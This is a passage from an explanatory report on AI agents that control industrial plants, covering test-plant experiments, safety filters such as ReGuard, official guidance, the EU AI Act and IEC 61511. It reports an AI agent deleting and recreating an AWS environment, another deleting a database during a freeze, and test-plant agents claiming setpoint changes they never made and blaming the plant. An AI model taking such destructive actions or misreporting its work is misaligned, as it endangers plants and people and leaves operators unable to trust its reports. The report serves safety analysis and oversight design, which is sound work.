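The second incident happened in December 2025 at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report that cites four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The report says the interruption lasted 13 hours.

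Amazon blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the event affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that by default Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS incident entirely false.

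These accounts are compatible on the main point. The newspaper's sources describe the action the agent selected, while Amazon explains why nothing stopped it. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual action. The permissions probably would have allowed it in either case, which is a good reason to enforce the same limits on people and tools.

None of these accounts mentions a written instruction that Kiro broke. The missing limit was a role restricted to the permissions the task needed. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but this did not prevent the interruption, and Amazon does not say whether the engineer approved the action or had changed the default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

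*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) covered reports that, after separate problems with its shopping site, Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied that it requires this.

### Agents on a test plant and industrial simulators

Tests on industrial equipment need to score task success and broken limits separately, because an agent can reach its target by breaking a limit, or stay within every limit and still fail the task.

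Joo and Kim let agents change setpoints on their real test plant in 14 runs. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving a test chamber, and it reached the target band every time. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and it reached the target band in four. In one of the two failures, the agent sent no command for three hours.

No setpoint changed except through the interface, which refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one exceeded the permitted step. Many of the refusals show agents discovering their limits rather than ignoring them, because the researchers had deliberately not told them which setpoint they could change or what its limits were. The runs are still good evidence that the interface worked, because it stopped real violations.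 One check was not tested because no person adjusted the plant during a run.

The agents' own reports were much less reliable. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes, and for four of these it gave values it claimed to have read back. When it found the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on these reports would have been misinformed about the plant, so the log has to come from the interface.

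Most runs used GLM-5.2, a large model that organisations can run on their own computers. Depending on the run, 24 to 68 per cent of its factual claims had no support in the readings and tool results it had just received. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, checked the plant before every reply, and 4 to 19 per cent of its claims were unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the main judge of these claims, which is a weakness, although a second model gave very similar scores.

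#### Programs written by language models

An agent can also write a program that a PLC then runs without the agent's involvement. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs on simulated machines that move parts and pass them between devices. It set 100 tasks and ran each program under several conditions, such as a gripper that closes slowly. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which wrote each program in a single attempt without seeing it run.

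| Tasks | Cases completed | Cases with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Moving devices, easy | 73% | 2% |
| Moving devices, medium | 76% | 7% |
| Moving devices, hard | 16% | 65% |
| Handling parts, easy | 98% | 0% |
| Handling parts, medium | 93% | 2% |
| Handling parts, hard | 28% | 32% |

The second percentage covers only cases in which the program ran. A case can count in both columns, because a program can finish its job and still break a safety rule while doing it. In the hard tasks, independent jobs share equipment, so the program has to keep them from interfering with each other. Most real plants have shared equipment, so the last row of each group is the most relevant to them.

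Among cases whose programs had passed a check on their format and their connections to the equipment, 37 per cent still ended in failure or a safety violation. Kim and colleagues also tried four methods that add steps such as automatic testing or formal verification, and found no consistent improvement.

A check on an AI system's output needs its own source of information about the plant. In one failure, an AI system wrote both a program and the properties used to verify it. The program and the properties both required the receiving device to confirm that it had a part before the first device let go. In the simulated plant, the receiving device could not receive the part until the first device let go, so the program passed verification and then waited forever. The neural networks that Luo and colleagues used in commercial buildings had a similar weakness, since the same networks chose the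 actions and checked their safety.

Other experiments report task success more clearly than safety. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), 88 per cent of the sequences that agents planned for a modular production system ran successfully and achieved their goals. The remaining 12 per cent could include both harmless failures and broken limits. A further test compared agents' commands with a reference answer in 100 scenarios, which measures correctness but does not distinguish a slightly inefficient command from a dangerous one.

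*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) reports physical experiments on small laboratory systems that respond slowly. It suggests that agents first advise on non-critical matters before they receive closed-loop control. Its agents relied on commercial cloud services, so a plant that copied the design would need a fallback in case the connection was lost.

### Replacing an unsafe command

When Joo and Kim's interface refused a command, the old setpoint stayed in force and the plant kept running safely. Refusing a command is not always safe, however. If a car is heading for an obstacle and its guardrail blocks the agent's steering command, the car still hits the obstacle.

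*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a safety filter for language-model agents that supplies a safer action when it rejects one. Like the simplest safety filters for aircraft, ReGuard switches to a fallback, but it is a small language model and works from a written description of the situation.

ReGuard learned, through reinforcement learning in simulators, to estimate how close the system would come to failure after each possible action if the agent then did everything it could to avoid failure. The margin before failure was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in a driving test, and the money left in the user's budget in a shopping test. ReGuard lets the agent's action go ahead if the estimated margin is positive and otherwise substitutes its own action.

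The first driving test compared different models' ability to steer a simulated vehicle safely, with each model in control throughout.

| Model in control | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller given the vehicle's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
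| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The first row is an upper bound, since a real system never knows its exact state. ReGuard came fairly close to that bound and did far better than much larger models that had no special training. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and newer models might do better.

In the next test, ReGuard supervised other language models as they drove. Pandya and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that they had retrained for driving. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever the classifier detected danger. Of the two, only ReGuard helped more vehicles reach the goal.

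Adding a recovery controller to Llama Guard did not help much either. Llama Guard had learned to recognise actions that would cause a crash immediately, and by then it was often too late to steer away. The guardrail in the invented computer room that waited for 26 °C also acted too late. ReGuard's monitor and fallback were trained together, so the monitor tended to intervene while the fallback could still work.

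In the shopping test, the agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart below 50 dollars. ReGuard succeeded on 7 of 8 starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. Three smaller models succeeded on 4 or 5. Eight carts are too few to distinguish between these models with much confidence.

A third test put ReGuard in an advisory role, warning a simulated driver played by another language model. Safe arrivals rose from 45 to 64 per cent. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, they rose from 26 to 42 per cent. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so the test measured only how well it could word a warning.

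These results support training the monitor and the fallback together, but ReGuard is far from ready for a plant. It failed in nearly one in five driving trials, and its monitor detected only 56 per cent of the actions from which the fallback could not recover. Unlike a range limit, it offers no guarantees, because the filter is also a learned model. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that it needs a simulator with reliable information about safety, and that each version enforces one fixed set of limits. Operators can change a range limit by editing a number, but a new limit for ReGuard would probably require more training.

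### What external checks miss

An external check may pass a permitted command that has the wrong purpose. In an example from He and Yu, an agent has to free space on a backup disk. It finds a folder named "active", misreads the name and deletes the contents, which are the database's only usable restore points. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command matches every approved pattern. A log would record the deletion only after the data was gone. A human reviewer could catch the mistake, but He and Yu expect people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour to become careless.

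One proposal is to send each request, with its supporting evidence, to a panel of language models that cannot change anything themselves. The models play different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some of them can veto a request. In tests based on 500 invented software scenarios, a single model approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe requests and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The median delay was between about 1.5 and 4 seconds, depending on the level of risk. A cooling plant could tolerate that delay, but it might be too long for a fast process.

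That is a large improvement, but He and Yu were testing their own product, and the safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where an agent's purpose is hardest to judge. They also warn that models with similar training can make the same mistake, so the panel has to mix different kinds of model.

A sequence of individually allowed commands can also cause harm. Suppose the agent in the chilled-water plant may close either of two outlet valves, because water can still flow through the other. If it closes both, the pump pushes against a blocked pipe and overheats. An interface that checks each command only against a list of allowed actions would pass both commands. One that also checks the current plant state would stop the second, if someone had written a rule against closing both valves. Ramnauth and colleagues say that most guardrail software for language models checks inputs and outputs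 one at a time and does not enforce limits over a long interaction.

Some commands cause damage when repeated too often, such as switching a chiller on and off. To enforce a rule like the two-hour minimum that Luo and colleagues used, the interface must record earlier commands, including those from other agents and from people.

A false plant state can defeat every stage of the interface, because all the checks may rely on the same wrong reading. In what Or calls a "silent failure", a system authorises an action that the true physical state does not permit, or authorises one without enough evidence, and then keeps running as if nothing were wrong. One defence is to authorise an action only if it satisfies the limits in every state that the readings could plausibly represent.

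Under this stricter rule, the interface would have rejected the command for pump 2 that it previously accepted. If the gauge can be wrong by 0.3 bar, the true pressure could be 2.3 bar when the gauge reads 2.0, and the pressure at 80 per cent speed would then be 2.3 × (80/60)² = 4.1 bar. At 75 per cent speed the worst case is 3.6 bar, so the agent could still deliver most of the extra water.

The rule works only if the true state is among those it checks. If a gauge were stuck at 2.0 bar while the real pressure was 3.0 bar, the rule would still approve the command. A panel of language models would also approve it if they all relied on that gauge, but a second gauge would expose the fault.

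## What official guidance, law and safety standards require

Few of the checks in the pump example are legally required today. The most detailed official advice on them is voluntary, and the European Union's binding rules for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply until December 2027. Industrial safety standards are stricter, but the main ones predate modern AI. These standards protect a plant mostly by keeping its safety functions separate from everything else.

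### The December 2025 guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The advice is for companies that run infrastructure such as power and water, and it covers machine learning, language models and AI agents.

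The agencies hold people responsible for safety whatever tools they use. If an AI only makes recommendations, these can go through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies are more wary of an AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators know about it. They recommend limiting direct control without a human in the loop. Where an AI does have direct control, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a second sensor.

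Operators at Google and Swissgrid found advisory mode too much work, so calling a person only in unusual cases seems a sensible compromise, as long as the call comes early enough. In the hypothetical computer room, a call at 26 °C would be too late.

#### Operating bounds and the return to non-AI control

The guidance asks operators to set safe operating bounds for their devices, mainly to detect trouble. Operation outside those bounds could indicate a security problem or "drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as the plant changes. Detection is weaker protection than a range limit, which blocks an out-of-range command whether or not anyone notices it. The agencies also mention checking that an agent's outputs stay within expected bounds, but an operator could follow much of this advice and still have only an alarm, with no enforced limit.

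They also expect experienced operators to move from fixed thresholds towards anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. This could catch a thermometer stuck at a believable 24 °C. But an anomaly detector is much harder to test than a fixed trigger, which engineers can check with a single false reading. Keeping the fixed threshold and adding anomaly detection would be safer.

Operators should also decide in advance when the plant will return to non-AI control, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below a performance or safety threshold. The guidance doesn't give values for these thresholds. In the computer room, fixed logic could take over if the air reached 25.7 °C, or if the AI's temperature predictions had been more than 0.5 °C wrong for an hour, which could happen while the room was still cool.

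The fallback can be conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want emergency procedures to cover how to bypass or replace the AI, and staff to keep practising the manual work. Staff should also learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature reading or their own senses. That would help a plant like the one in Japan, where the fallback was an experienced person adjusting two valves by hand.

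#### Logs and data flows

CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity, separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators can then tell who or what made a change. At Amazon, the Kiro agent acted under an engineer's role, so a log that recorded only the role would not have distinguished the agent's actions from the engineer's.

The agencies prefer designs in which the plant's network sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. Where data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer. An attacker who takes over the AI then has no ready-made path to the equipment.

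This works well for an AI that only gives advice. In closed-loop mode, the AI also has to send commands back, as Google's cloud program did every five minutes, so outbound data is not enough. A narrow interface that accepts only certain setpoints, like the one in the pump example, could carry those commands without opening the rest of the network. The guidance does not explain how to build such an interface.

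#### Language models and explanations

The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because a model can produce a plausible but false reading or answer. They do not exclude language models from other work, and expect them mostly in business systems, possibly using data exported from the plant.

"Safety" here means physical safety, but it can be hard to tell which setpoint changes affect it. Raising the temperature of the computer room's cooling water from 7 to 10 °C to save energy, for example, overheats the room. A cautious operator would let a language model propose such a change only if something other than the model decides whether it is safe.

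The guidance also encourages operators to ask for AI outputs that document how the AI reached its decision. But the agencies call it "an open question" whether current explanation tools are adequate for OT. The control-room experiments do not settle this, because none included bad advice.

#### Advice without test results

The document is voluntary and gives no test results for any of its measures. It sensibly advises testing first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic hardware outside production, and only then on the live plant. Its worked business case, in which an AI predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, is fictional, and the agencies made up its target of a 25 per cent cut in downtime.

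A second example, on monitoring, also concerns predictive maintenance, and the AI in it can only read the plant's data. The agencies therefore give no worked example of an AI that moves a valve, the case where operators most need one. BP and several companies that sell security products contributed useful experience to the guidance, but this does not replace published tests.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

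The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 3 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. For critical infrastructure, Recital 55 in the Act's preamble describes it more narrowly, as a component that directly protects the infrastructure, people or property but that the system can function without. Examples are water pressure monitoring systems and, in cloud computing centres, fire alarm control systems. The recital excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

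These descriptions can give different answers for an AI that runs a process. If an AI controls the pumps in a city's water supply, a bad command could burst a main, so the AI seems to meet the second part of the Article 3 definition. But the pumps need a controller to run at all, so under the recital's description the AI may be part of normal operation and not a safety component. A recital helps courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so operators should not assume the AI is exempt. They should also check the 2024 definition against the amended text.

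The EU AI Act's list of critical infrastructure does not include chemical plants. An AI like the one on the butadiene column could still be high-risk if it were a safety component of a product, such as pressure equipment, that EU law requires an outside body to assess. The Act excludes AI used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the F-16 systems.

A listed system is also exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Its provider, the company that develops or supplies it, must document that assessment.

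The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, they now start on 2 August 2028. Operators have more time to prepare, but until the duties apply, they cannot assume that the duties have made a supplier's product safer.

#### Human oversight under Article 14

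Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system in a safe state.

The article does not require a person to approve each action, so it permits closed-loop control. The amount of oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

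The requirement to stop in a safe state is hard to meet for a physical process. A stop button that held the chilled water at 10 °C would have the same defect as the 737 MAX's cutout switches, because the computer room would keep warming. To meet the requirement, the button would probably have to start a fallback controller.

The duty on automation bias is easier to satisfy in form only. The Act does not prescribe a test in which operators receive bad recommendations, so a provider might try to rely on a warning and some training, even though a warning would not show whether operators catch the AI's mistakes.

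Article 26 gives separate duties to the deployer, which would usually be the plant's operator. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the operators at the Japanese plant had had clear authority of this kind, they might not have needed to make their phone calls.

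For listed uses in critical infrastructure, providers can assess their own compliance without an outside review of the design. They still need a risk management process, test results and technical documentation that an authority can demand. These requirements go far beyond voluntary guidance, but self-assessed compliance doesn't guarantee a safe design. Boeing, for example, concluded that its original MCAS design complied with the rules.

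### Separating control from safety functions

Industrial safety standards instead focus on how much a plant can rely on a safety function when it is needed. IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), applies this approach to safety instrumented systems in process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. It is not a law, but regulators often expect companies to follow it, and contracts often require them to.

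The standard distinguishes the ordinary control system from the safety instrumented system. The ordinary system must be separate and independent enough that its faults cannot compromise the safety functions, unless it also meets the standard. Engineers must treat any hardware or software the two systems share as safety equipment if it could disable a safety function.

For AI, this favours an arrangement like Yokogawa's, with the AI inside the ordinary control system and the shut-off devices outside that system. The AI then does not need to be verified, because the safety case does not depend on it. A range limit inside the ordinary control system still helps, but under IEC 61511 engineers may assume that it reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most.

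Safety functions have integrity levels from 1 to 4. For a function that a plant seldom needs, level 2 means it fails between once in every 100 and once in every 1,000 times it has to act. The operator has to support that figure with calculations and repeated equipment tests.

Separation does not make the AI's behaviour irrelevant, as an invented example shows:

accident rate = how often the plant needs the safety function × chance that it fails

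Suppose a plant's pressure reaches the shutdown point once in 10 years, and the shutdown fails 1 time in 200. An accident then happens about once in 2,000 years. If an AI saves energy by running the plant closer to the limit, and the pressure now reaches the shutdown point once a year, an accident happens about once in 200 years, even though the shutdown equipment has not changed.

IEC 61511 requires operators to compare how often they need a safety function with the rate they assumed in the design. An operator who introduces an AI must therefore keep counting shutdown demands and revise the safety case if those demands become more frequent.

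#### Using AI inside the safety function

IEC 61511 builds on IEC 61508, a more general standard. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 contains little about AI. Its software part lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. A developer can still use the technique but has to justify it to the assessor.

Conventional methods trace each requirement to a piece of code and then test or analyse that code. This is difficult with a trained neural network because it has no line of code that corresponds to "close the valve above 4 bar". Engineers can test the network's responses, but they cannot review its logic in the same way.

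ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a joint technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, classifies AI partly by whether existing safety standards can cover the technology and partly by how the AI relates to the safety function. AI that makes decisions within that function needs the strongest justification. The report has a separate category for AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, as the energy-saving AI did by making shutdowns more frequent. AI isolated well enough to have no effect on the function is a much smaller concern.

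A technical report gives guidance but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC committees have been developing a more formal specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and the IEC is preparing a third edition of IEC 61508. Both were still drafts in 2025, so operators should check their status before starting a project. CISA and its partners warn that most international AI standards suit ordinary IT better than OT, and that AI may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires.

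### US guidance on incidents with AI agents

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which includes advice on what to do when an AI agent goes beyond its task. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. An executive order told US agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

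The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so they are not rules for running a plant. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes, the isolated environments in which developers test models.

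The document defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A footnote includes manipulating physical actuators without authorisation among these actions. Deleting a database during a freeze, as Replit's agent did, seems to meet the definition. An agent that follows malicious text planted in a log would not meet it, because the agencies treat an attacker's instructions as instructions. A plant needs protection from both, since a wrongly closed valve does the same damage either way.

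NIST, NSA and CISA recommend telling an agent the bounds of its task, but also giving it only the access it needs, sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and building a way to stop it quickly. Developers should expect agents to find and exploit configuration errors often. They should have both people and AI test the controls, but use AI testers only where an action outside their task could not harm critical systems. For a plant, that means running the AI tests on a simulator or test rig.

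The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that organisations should have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or is tampered with. Before restarting an agent, they should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work.

Shutting down an agent in a sandbox is usually harmless, but a plant keeps running after its agent stops. If the monitor fails while an agent is lowering the computer room's water temperature, stopping the agent could leave the water too warm. An operator who applies this advice to OT also needs a fallback for when the agent is shut down.

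The agencies also define near-misses as cases where an incident was a foreseeable or imminent risk but did not happen, and ask organisations to share them voluntarily. Near-miss reports could be especially useful for guardrails because they would show how often a limit stopped something harmful, which accident reports alone reveal little about.

The December 2025 guidance already covered agents in OT, although National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the later document as the first government effort to help designers and deployers reduce the risks of AI agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and may add a part on AI malfunctions and other unintended actions. Participants in the workshop behind that plan warned that an agent's failure could develop faster than people can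 respond.

### What an operator would have to show

T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, a project for electric utilities led by the research organisation EPRI with more than 25 founding members, including NERC. The project plans to produce a list of failure modes, guardrails and levels of autonomy, along with templates for suppliers and utilities to document an AI's risks. It also plans an open-source toolkit for assessing different uses of AI.

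One academic proposal, AAIGF-E, contains 111 controls for electricity systems. Its checklist may help an operator find a missing safeguard, but operators are not required to follow it, and ticking off a control does not show that the AI will stay within its limits.

| Source | Status | What an operator would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 for listed high-risk uses | Trained overseers with authority, monitoring and retained logs; the provider shows design, testing and risk management |
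| IEC 61511 | A standard that regulators or contracts may require | Separation, a supported failure probability, repeat tests, and a record of demands on the safety function |
| CISA and partners | Voluntary | Nothing; could use its advice on bounds, logs and fallback as a checklist |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Voluntary, mainly for AI developers | Nothing under the practices themselves, although other reporting laws may apply |
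| SAFERai.power | Industry project in development | Nothing yet; members plan shared evidence templates |
| AAIGF-E | Academic proposal | Nothing |

If a regulator visited the invented chilled-water plant, what its operators had to prove would depend on which rules applied. Under IEC 61511, they would need to show that an independent shutdown works and state how often they expect it to fail. Under the AI Act, they would need to name the people who oversee the AI and hand over its logs, if the AI counted as a high-risk safety component. If they had followed only the voluntary guidance, their limits might be excellent, but nobody could require them to prove it.

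Even under the binding duties, outsiders would have little to examine. An operator can keep its records of shutdowns and overrides private, and a provider can share most of its test results only with the authorities. A company could therefore meet all its obligations and still publish an account as incomplete as those from Google and Yokogawa.
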